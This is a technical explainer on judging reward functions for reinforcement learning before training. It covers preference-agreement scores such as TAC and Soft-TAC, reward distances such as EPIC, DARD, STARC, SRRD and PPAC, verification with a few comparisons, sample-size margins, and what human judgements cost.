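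Most of the choices were also between a reward function that often worked and one that almost never did. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged less than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52. Two bad reward functions accounted for eight of the pairs. The losing functions in those 11 pairs all appear to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the same fault that kept an agent drinking forever in the earlier study. Choosing between two decent reward functions would be a harder test.

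Participants could also succeed by picking the higher score, without understanding anything. The study did not compare them with a program that always picked the higher score, so it can't show what their judgement added.

### Tuning a reward function with the score

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues ran a more demanding study in which people set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Its reward function has eight weights. Four apply to changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, two to using the main and side engines, and two to crashing and landing safely.

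This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips without seeing any rewards or other numbers and chose the better clip in each pair. The 11 participants, all with advanced degrees and experience of reinforcement learning, reviewed 15 of these pairs to learn what the researcher wanted. They then adjusted the weights as often as they liked.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the TAC or not. After every change, five people saw only the return of each trajectory, so they could check pair by pair whether the expert's choice had the higher return. The other six saw the same returns plus the TAC. Because both groups had the returns, the experiment tested the value of adding a summary score.

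The researchers trained agents on each person's final weights and ran 125 test landings. A landing counted as a success if the spacecraft touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

| Group | TAC of final weights | Successful landings | Rounds of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
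| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. The 0.20 comes entirely from one person, since nobody else in that group produced an agent that ever landed on the pad. People who saw the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.02). They averaged only slightly fewer rounds of tuning, 44 compared with 50, and the study did not report how long the rounds took.

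The difference in success was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. If the person whose agents landed 60% of the time had failed completely, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The group with the score also rated its experience of reward design slightly higher (5.8 against 5.0 out of 7). That difference was not significant, but only a very large difference would be with groups of six and five.

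The individual results also show that TAC only loosely predicts whether trained agents succeed. Agents trained on one person's weights, which scored 0.68, never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another's, which scored 0.62, landed there every time. The simulator's standard reward function would fail a cutoff of 0.7, since it also scores only 0.62 on the expert's preferences, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad in every test.

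One reason for such gaps is that a reward function can describe a goal well but be hard to learn from. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 and a success rate of 17% gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This matches the expert's main goal, but an agent that has never landed safely can't tell from the reward whether it is getting closer. The score measures whether the ordering is right, but not how easily an algorithm can find the top-ranked behaviour.

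### Learning a reward function by maximising the score

If people need more than 40 rounds to raise the score by hand, a program could do it instead. Most learning programs improve a reward function by checking how a tiny change in each weight affects a measure of success. TAC doesn't work as that measure because a tiny change usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same.

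Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which changes smoothly:

Soft-TAC = the average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. With α = 1, a pair scores 0.46 if the preferred trajectory's return is higher by 0.5, 0.995 if it is higher by 3, and −0.995 if it is lower by 3. As α grows, the score approaches 1 for every correctly ordered pair and −1 for every wrongly ordered pair, so Soft-TAC approaches ordinary TAC for data without ties.

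The usual training method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, corrects bad mistakes much more strongly than Soft-TAC does. Suppose the preferred trajectory scores 5 lower than the other. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the strength of the correction is 0.99 under the usual method but only about 0.0002 under Soft-TAC with α = 1, so Soft-TAC barely corrects the pair.

Soft-TAC barely responds to a label that the reward function strongly contradicts, which helps if the label is a mistake. The researchers prove that, as α grows without limit, random label errors don't change which reward function is best, provided that each label is more likely to be right than wrong and that some reward function fits all the correct labels. Their experiments used α = 1, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Ignoring a label is dangerous when the label is right, because Soft-TAC does almost nothing to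 correct a reward function that starts out ranking a fatal crash far above a parked car.

On Lunar Lander, agents trained on reward functions learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). People who tuned the weights using the score achieved a similar rate, 63%, but Soft-TAC required no manual tuning once the 148 preferences were available.

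The differences were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. When the preferences favoured fast driving, Soft-TAC produced an average lap time of 270.7 seconds, against 277.7 for the usual method, but the two methods' reward functions had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965. They ranked the recorded drives almost identically but gave progress along the track very different weights, about 7 and 0.5, while the other weights stayed fixed.

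Reward functions with low scores also sometimes produced the preferred behaviour. When the preferences favoured timid driving, most of the reward functions learned with Soft-TAC scored −0.27, which means they disagreed with the preferences more often than they agreed. Agents trained on them still drove timidly, averaging one collision per race compared with 4.4 under the game's standard reward function. The researchers tested the most timid versions of each agent, but they did so for both reward functions, so this selection alone does not explain the difference.

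## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

TAC compares a reward function with a person's ranking. A researcher who already has a trusted reward function can instead calculate how far a candidate is from it. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no trained agent or new human judgements. Later measures fix flaws in EPIC, but they all still require a trusted reward function.

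### Why subtracting the rewards misleads

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the obvious method, subtracting one set of rewards from the other, can overstate or understate the distance between them. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates huge differences but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If every reward is either 0.001 or −0.001, flipping all the signs changes each reward by only 0.002 but reverses the ranking.

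Potential-based shaping causes the same trouble. Suppose a robot is either at home or away, and at each step it can choose where to be next. The discount factor is 0.5. Here are three reward functions for it:

- *Home* gives 1 for every step that ends at home.
- *Shaped home* is the same but with added hints, based on a potential of 4 at home and 0 away.
- *Arrivals* gives 1 only for coming home from away.

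Under Home and Shaped home, the best policy is to go home and stay there. Under Arrivals, the best policy is to go back and forth forever, because staying at home earns nothing. But subtracting the rewards makes Home look more similar to Arrivals than to Shaped home, because Home and Arrivals differ on only one of the four possible moves, by 1, while Home and Shaped home differ on three, by as much as 4.

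### EPIC step by step

EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form (a *canonical form*) that removes shaping. For a move from state s to state s′, this is

standard form = reward + γ × (average from s′) − (average from s) − γ × (overall average)

The average from a state is the mean reward for moves that start there, over all actions and destinations. Under Shaped home, staying away earns 0 and coming home earns 3, so the average from away is 1.5. Leaving home earns −4 and staying there earns −1, so the average from home is −2.5. The overall average is −0.5. The standard form for coming home is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

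Each cell below gives the original reward, then its standard form:

| Move | Home | Shaped home | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.375 |
| Come home | 1 → 0.5 | 3 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.375 |
| Leave home | 0 → −0.5 | −4 → −0.5 | 0 → 0.125 |
| Stay home | 1 → 0.5 | −1 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.125 |

Home and Shaped home now match exactly. The potential of 4 lowers the reward for every move that starts at home, but it lowers the average reward from home by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel the change for moves that end at home and remove any constant.

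The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation r between the two standard forms over a sample of moves, known as the *coverage distribution*. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward has no effect. The last step converts r to a distance:

distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. If all four moves count equally, Home and Shaped home have a distance of 0. Home and Arrivals have a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53.

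The first step is unnecessary when both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, because converting them to the standard form then only subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) skips this step when comparing goal-based rewards with rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

### What EPIC predicts about trained agents

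EPIC can reveal differences between reward functions that training an agent would not show. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a route with a 1-point penalty to avoid risking a fall with a 4-point penalty. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which shows that they differ even if nobody has tested an agent on a slippery grid.

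In a larger experiment, a simulated agent had to get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The researchers trained agents on several reward functions and scored the agents with the ground-truth reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They learned four of the reward functions from data that a program generated using the ground-truth reward.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from ground truth | Return in original maze | Return with wall moved |
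|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | about 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents performed well when the distance was small, even in the maze that the researchers had not used to learn the rewards or measure the distances. The distance was much less informative among agents that performed badly, since those at 0.397 and 0.894 did about equally badly.

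The researchers designed Mirage to defeat EPIC. It matches the ground truth everywhere except around one spot far from the goal, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. The table uses a mixture of moves from a random policy and an expert. Mirage's distance was 0.017 with the random policy's moves alone and 0.00005 with the expert's moves alone. Both distances are smaller than those of any of the learned reward functions, because neither policy often went near the spot. EPIC therefore depends on coverage, as TAC does, although it uses a sample of single moves instead of whole trajectories.

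Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm a small distance can hide. Regret here means the return, measured by the trusted reward function, that an agent loses by following the candidate's best policy instead of the trusted one's:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the trusted rewards. K reflects the sample's coverage, and grows if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The limit on the possible loss holds however the environment responds to actions, and it approaches zero as the distance does.

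Unless the distance is tiny, the limit can be far higher than the real loss. With Home as the trusted reward function and Arrivals as the candidate, K is 4 and the root-mean-square reward is 0.71, so the limit is about 48. A robot that starts away from home can earn at most 2 under Home, and one that goes back and forth earns 1.33, so the real loss is 0.67.

### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's averages deliberately include moves from every state to every other state, even impossible ones, because a move that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment. Including impossible moves causes problems for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so the reward model's output for it is arbitrary, yet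 EPIC includes that output in its averages.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to predict where the agent could go from s and from s′, and takes the averages over those moves. The correlation and the distance formula stay the same.

In a simulated robot arm task, agents trained on a reward model learned from reward labels scored 82.3, about the same as those trained on the ground truth. Agents trained on a reward model learned from comparisons scored only 32.8. When distances were computed on moves from a random policy, the EPIC distance to the ground truth was smaller for the worse model (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). DARD ranked the two models correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one, despite the large difference in the agents' behaviour.

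DARD needs an accurate model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change much. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model hides the real differences. It also doesn't exclude every impossible move. To compute one of its averages, DARD pairs places the agent could reach from s with places it could reach from s′, and there may be no way to get from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues constructed an example in which two reward functions agree on every possible move but still have a DARD distance above zero.

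### Soundness and STARC

A distance is *sound* if a small value guarantees that using one reward function in place of the other does little harm. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that the candidate reward function ranks at least as high. The switch may lower the expected return under the trusted reward function. Soundness requires this loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible expected returns, to be at most some fixed multiple of the distance.

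Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Rewards for impossible moves can make it fail. Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for teleporting home, but give exactly opposite small rewards for the moves a robot can really make. The teleporting reward dominates the correlation, so the distance is almost zero, although the two functions rank the robot's real options in opposite orders. This doesn't contradict EPIC's limit on regret, because that limit grows with the size of the rewards. Here the limit is far greater than anything the robot could earn. DARD skips impossible moves in its averages, but this may not be enough. Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a limit on regret for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether it is sound.

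They propose a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The version they tested most replaces the reward for each action with an average over the places where the action might lead, so rewards for impossible moves disappear. It removes shaping with V, the expected return of some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random:

standard form = average of [reward − V(s) + γV(s′)]

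It then divides each standard form by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. In the example of the robot at home or away, every move is possible, and this method gives the same standard forms as EPIC if the fixed policy is random.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and *complete*, meaning that a large distance guarantees some switch of policy would cause a large loss. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other sound and complete measure must agree with STARC to within constant factors, so there is little room for a fundamentally better one. These guarantees assume a finite number of states and actions, and the constants can be too large for the guarantees to be of much practical use.

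In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC measure. Each environment had only 32 states, so exact calculation was feasible. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped version of the ground-truth reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. They suspect that noise inflated it. The estimates still put the five reward functions in the expected order, so they were more useful for ranking candidates than for judging one alone.

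### Distances when most moves are missing

Engineers often have only a log of recorded moves and their rewards. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting and ending square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC's standard form becomes unreliable on such sparse data. The usual estimate of its averages divides by the number of moves that should exist, not the number in the log, so the hints no longer cancel.

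They demonstrated this with randomly shaped versions of one reward function, which should all have the same standard form. The versions matched when every move was available. With about a third of the moves missing, one move's reward in standard form had a standard deviation of 2.84 across the versions, although its unshaped reward was only 1. With 77% missing, the standard deviation rose to 7.36.

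Their own measure, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over the kinds of move that the log contains and adds four more terms to cancel the leftover shaping. They prove that if the log contains nearly all the ordinary moves from one state to the next, SRRD's worst-case error from shaping, relative to the largest possible standard form, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were known. With game scores from StarCraft II, accuracy was 76.5% with SRRD, 69.5% with DARD and 67.4% with EPIC. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. These results show that SRRD is good at recognising related reward functions, but not that it predicts which ones produce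 good agents.

These tests exclude STARC because calculating V for each reward function can take almost as much computation as training a policy, and direct comparison is supposed to avoid that computation.

### What to use when there is no trusted reward function

All these distances work well on benchmarks, where the researchers wrote the ground-truth reward themselves. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers EPIC, DARD and STARC, and recommends such distances when a dataset includes ground-truth rewards. Sometimes researchers need the true reward even to choose the sample. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates EPIC on 2,000 observations, half from a random policy and half from one trained on the true reward. But as Muslimani and colleagues point out, someone designing a reward function from scratch usually has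 no true reward to compare it with.

Gleave and colleagues suggest training a reward model on a large set of human preference data and using it as a stand-in for the true reward. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.2 from the stand-in, the candidate is at most 0.3 from the true reward. But nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from the true reward when that reward exists only as people's values. The stand-in also inherits any bias in the human judgements, as does a candidate trained on them.

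EPIC also compares the sizes of rewards, which preferences may not determine (as with the prizes worth 9 and 11). A reward model that ranks every pair correctly could therefore still be a poor reference.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest learning reward functions with several methods, grouping those that are close together and trusting the larger groups more. This assumes that different methods make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all learn from the same biased judgements.

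Muslimani and colleagues say TAC can also compare two reward functions, using the second function's ranking in place of a person's. The calculation needs only returns, so it avoids impossible moves and works with any set of complete trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* argues for using TAC rather than testing a trained policy because TAC checks the ranking of all the trajectories, not just those at the top.

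As before, the trajectories in each pair must start in the same place. Gleave and colleagues tried a similar measure, based on the correlation between two reward functions' returns. On a task with random starting points, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions. A high TAC is evidence of alignment when one of the rankings comes from a person, but if it compares two untrustworthy reward functions, it shows only that they agree.

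**PPAC.** In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a method that starts from comparisons between trajectories and generates a longer ranking automatically. The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) has four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
2. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
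3. Move the policy towards the better actions in small steps, saving a series of policies along the way. In theory, each is better than the last.
4. Run these policies, calculate their average returns under the candidate reward function, and correlate that ranking with the order in which the policies were produced.

The result runs from −1 to 1. Generating the policies takes some training, but engineers can then reuse them for every candidate. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot, with reward functions of known quality:

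| Reward function | STARC distance (lower is better) | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shaped ground truth | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1 | −0.93 |

PPAC was the only one of the three to give the first two reward functions the same score and separate the rest in the right order. STARC had access to the ground truth but still gave the shaped version of it a distance of 0.67, probably because of the same estimation problem as before. The test put TAC at a disadvantage because every comparison was between a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, and even a reward function with a distracting bonus can rank such different agents correctly. TAC might have done better with the 20 policies that PPAC used, since much of PPAC's advantage may come from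 its harder comparisons.

PPAC also relies on the strong assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert whose behaviour is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from one worse policy. The experiment fitted this assumption well because the researchers took the trajectories from two agents, without human judgements. In real comparisons, people often pick the better of two bad trajectories, and the same policy may produce the preferred trajectory in one pair and the rejected one in another. PPAC would then treat mediocre behaviour as expert behaviour and favour candidate reward functions that do the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates in the second step can be unreliable when there are few comparisons, and that a high score applies only to the kinds of behaviour the trajectories cover.

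### Which of the two is better?

Distance is symmetric, so it does not show which of two reward functions is better. Home and Arrivals are 0.53 apart whether the designer wants a robot that stays at home or one that makes repeated deliveries, although the better reward function depends on which the designer wants. Two reward functions can also be close together because they share a fault, so a small distance does not mean that either is good.

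Measuring both candidates against a third reward function ranks them only by how close they are to it. Even with a perfect reference, the closer candidate can lead to worse behaviour. In the maze, Mirage was slightly closer to the ground truth than one of the rewards learned from demonstrations (distances of 0.397 and 0.404), but agents trained on it did worse.

Measuring the distance can still help an engineer decide whether to collect human judgements. If two candidates have a STARC distance of zero, they rank every policy the same way, so human judgements about policies could not separate them. If the distance is large, the engineer can look for behaviours that the two rank differently and ask people which they prefer. For Home and Arrivals, the engineer would only need to ask whether the robot should stay at home or keep leaving and coming back.

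## How many judgements are needed and what they cost

The number of human judgements an engineer needs depends on what they can assume. If a reward function is a weighted sum of known features and people never make mistakes, a few comparisons can prove that it leads to the right behaviour. Without those assumptions, the engineer has to estimate from a sample how well the reward function agrees with people, which can take hundreds of judgements.

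### Proving alignment with a few comparisons

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design a "driver's test" for robots, a short list of questions that separates robots with the right values from the rest. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that the robot always maximises some reward function built from the same features as the person's.

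Under these assumptions, every comparison rules out some weights. If the robot prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, its weights must give A the higher return:

weights · (features of A − features of B) > 0

If every possible set of weights is a point in space, this condition cuts the space in two, and the robot's weights must lie on one side. The aim is to choose cuts that leave only weights producing the right behaviour.

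In one example, a robot on a small island has to reach a goal without entering the water. The person's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot in this world. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to walking further on land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

A simplified version without discounting shows why so few judgements are enough. Let L and W be the robot's weights for land and water. Finishing now must be better than crossing another square of land first, so L < 0. Suppose the robot can reach the goal by crossing either six squares of land, or two of land and one of water. Preferring the dry route means that 6L > 2L + W, so W < 4L. If L is −1, W must be below −4. The test doesn't need to find the exact weights, because W = −5 and W = −50 both satisfy this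 condition and lead to the same route.

Each wrong action in each square gives a condition like this, but most are redundant. If one fork in the path requires water to be more than four times as bad as land, a fork that requires it to be more than twice as bad adds nothing. Brown and colleagues use a program to remove the redundant conditions. In random grid worlds, every misaligned robot failed the preference tests built this way.

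The conditions have to be strict. If ties counted as passes, a reward function that gives everything 0 would pass every test, even though it makes all behaviour equally good.

An engineer can work out a reward function's answer to each of these questions by calculating two returns, so the cost is in getting the right answers to compare it with. People have to supply those if nobody can write down what they want as a reward function. The test covers only the best behaviour in one environment, so a reward function that passes may still rank the user's last choice second, as in Gleave and colleagues' example.

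### What happens when people supply the answers

Brown and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated driving task, where a program replaced the person and used a hidden reward function to answer 10, 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. They turned the answers into a test by removing duplicates, near-ties and redundant questions, then measured how often the test correctly passed or failed other reward functions, about half of which were aligned. The best tests made no errors, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement.

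In a pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from how the researchers decided whether a reward function was really aligned, rather than from the test. They looked at one trajectory that scored well under the reward function, a procedure they describe as unjustified because it ignores situations that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

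A short test is also very sensitive to mistakes in people's answers. If they answer each question wrongly 10% of the time, all six answers will be right only 53% of the time. At the 20% error rate implied by the three-day retest of chatbot replies, this falls to 26%, so a perfectly aligned reward function would fail about three times in four. Removing near-ties helps because people make more mistakes on them, but it also makes the test easier to pass. In the pilot, accuracy rose as the researchers removed more near-ties, then fell as more misaligned reward functions passed.

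### Questions that halve the possibilities

Shi and Knox use the same geometry to find the weights. Their method creates new pairs of trajectories instead of choosing from recorded ones, and designs each pair so that the judgement will rule out a large part, ideally half, of the remaining possible weights.

Suppose a route planner's reward function depends only on time and cost, and a passenger values a minute at somewhere between $0 and $2. With this method, an evaluator could ask whether the passenger would rather arrive ten minutes sooner or save $10. If they would rather save the money, a minute is worth less than $1 to them, and the evaluator can next ask about saving $5. Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers it is less than 2 cents wide.

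With n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n × log(nR / ε)

where R is the size of the starting range and ε is the error the engineer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, extra precision is cheap. With eight weights, as in Lunar Lander, a starting range of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression comes to about 77 (using logarithms to base 2). Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only about 27. The true number also depends on a constant that the bound leaves out, so these figures show how the number grows, not how many questions a person would face.

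Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so either answer leaves some of them and the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also prevents the method from detecting mistakes. If the passenger misreads the first question, the later answers will narrow the weights to a wrong value. Asking some questions twice would catch some of these mistakes. Shi and Knox did not test the method on people. It also can't help if the reward function lacks a feature that people care about.

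### Estimating agreement from a sample

Many reward functions are not weighted sums of a few known features, and people do make mistakes. The usual alternative is to have people judge a random sample of pairs and calculate the agreement rate, a. With n pairs, its standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

The measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. For a rate of 70% measured on 100 pairs, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the margin is about 9 points either way. When there are no ties, the TAC equals 2 × (agreement rate) − 1, so its margin is twice as wide.

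| Pairs judged | Margin on an agreement rate of 70% | Margin on the matching TAC of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points | ±0.36 |
| 100 | ±9 points | ±0.18 |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | ±0.09 |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 points | ±0.04 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgements. With the 148 pairs that Muslimani and colleagues used for Lunar Lander, a TAC of 0.62 has a margin of about 0.13.

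These margins are too narrow in some common situations:

- **The pairs overlap.** Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 pairs, but one trajectory in the wrong place affects 11 of them.
- **One person did all the judging.** The margin then covers the choice of pairs but not how much other people would disagree.
- **The engineer stopped when the result looked good.** The formula assumes that the number of pairs was fixed beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes an alternative called a confidence sequence, which stays valid whenever the engineer stops.

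Random samples are also a poor way to look for rare, serious faults. If a reward function gets 100 random pairs right, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without an error. It is far cheaper to write a few pairs that target a suspected fault, such as a pair that compares a crash with a parked car.

### Two experiments on sample size

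Muslimani and colleagues tested how few trajectories the TAC needs. They calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions for the food-and-water grid world from 1,200 trajectories, then repeated the calculation with smaller samples. They measured how well the new scores matched the originals using Kendall's tau, the kind of rank correlation the TAC is based on. The comparisons column below gives estimates based on the N log N rule for sorting.

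| Trajectories | Comparisons needed to rank them | Correlation with scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 33 | 0.80 |
| 12 | about 43 | 0.83 |
| 25 | about 116 | 0.93 |
| 100 | about 660 | 0.98 |
| 500 | about 4,500 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.83 means that the small sample and the large one will put two randomly chosen reward functions in the same order about 91% of the time, ignoring ties. With 25 trajectories this rises to about 96%. The correlation also varied more with smaller samples. Its standard deviation over 50 repeats was 0.11 with 12 trajectories and 0.04 with 25.

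These numbers come from favourable conditions. The researchers used rankings with no human error, as in their user study. They also drew equal numbers of poor, middling and good trajectories, which are easier to tell apart than similar ones.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* gives a less encouraging result. Its system starts from a written instruction to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions, and a filter keeps the five with the highest TAC. The system trains an agent on each, and a vision-language model compares the agents in pairs. A person then comments on the winner, and the system adds the comments to the next round's instructions.

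The filter is useful only if a higher TAC before training predicts a better agent afterwards. To test this, the researchers pooled 400 of the vision-language model's preferences and calculated TACs from random subsets of different sizes. They checked how often the reward function with the higher TAC had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 or more preferences. The filter never had that many in the main experiments, so it probably did little to improve the results.

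In the grid world, the TAC scores from a small sample only had to reproduce those from a larger one, whereas in Gran Turismo the score had to predict the outcome of training, and the preferences contained the model's mistakes. The 400 pairs used to check the predictions included those used to calculate the scores, which may have made the predictions look better than they were. A dozen trajectories may be enough to reject a very bad reward function, but an engineer who wants to predict which of several plausible ones will train the best agent should plan for at least a hundred comparisons.

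### Comparing two candidates takes fewer judgements

Only contested pairs, which two candidates A and B rank differently, can show which candidate is better. If there are no ties,

difference in agreement rates = D × (2q − 1)

where D is the share of pairs on which the candidates disagree, and q is the share of those on which people side with A. If D is 0.1 and q is 0.7, A's agreement rate is 4 points higher than B's.

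With 100 random pairs, only about ten would be contested. The margin on q would be 28 points, and the margion on the difference would be nearly 6 points, which is larger than the difference. But an engineer can find contested pairs without human judgements, by calculating returns. A random set of 1,000 pairs should contain about 100 contested ones. Asking people about only those 100 reduces the margin on the difference to about 2 points, the same as asking about all 1,000.

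Contested pairs are often close calls, so people may make more mistakes on them. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a q of 0.7 looks like 0.6. That is half as far from an even split, so the engineer needs about four times as many answers to be equally sure that A is better. Judging only contested pairs is usually still cheaper than judging pairs at random.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the idea to ten reward models for chatbots. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they picked the ten pairs of replies on which the two models' scores disagreed most. This gave 450 comparisons out of a possible 10,000, since there were five replies to each of 1,000 questions. The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its contested pairs and the worst on 24.9%.

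These percentages don't measure the models' overall accuracy. When two models disagree about a pair, one of them has to be wrong, so the average across all ten models is 50%. The engineer also can't use the formula above to recover the overall difference, because these were the most extreme disagreements, not a random sample. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the ranking reflects how well the reward models agree with Claude. The method would work the same way with human judges.

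### Time and pay

The time a judgement takes depends mainly on how much a person has to watch or read. People needed a few seconds to compare Christiano and colleagues' very short clips. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing paintings took 10.7 seconds per painting. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judging chatbot responses took just under a minute for each, not counting idle pauses. When they also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes.

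Long texts take even longer to compare. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people spent 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. When they also marked particular passages, the task took only 9% longer. If reading takes up most of the time, it makes sense to ask people for more than just which answer they prefer.

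Annotators earn little for each simple choice. Crowd workers in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of chatbot replies, or $0.30 a pair. Annotators for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) earned €14 an hour and were expected to compare about 90 pairs of code samples in that time, or about €0.16 a pair. In a version that required written reasons, annotators earned about €15 an hour for six pairs, or about €2.50 a pair.

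Skilled people charge more per hour, but rates vary widely. The code study offered experts €22 an hour for a survey. *MRMR* (2025) paid only about $7 an hour to people who checked questions in their own academic subject. Each question took ten minutes, so it still cost about $1.17.

Having three people judge each of 100 pairs takes 300 judgements. At these rates, they would cost:

| What people judge | Working time | Pay |
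|---|---|---|
| Code samples | 3.3 hours | €47 |
| Chatbot replies | about 5 hours | $90 |
| Code samples, with written reasons | 50 hours | €750 |
| Long answers, by experts paid €22 an hour | 35 hours | €770 |

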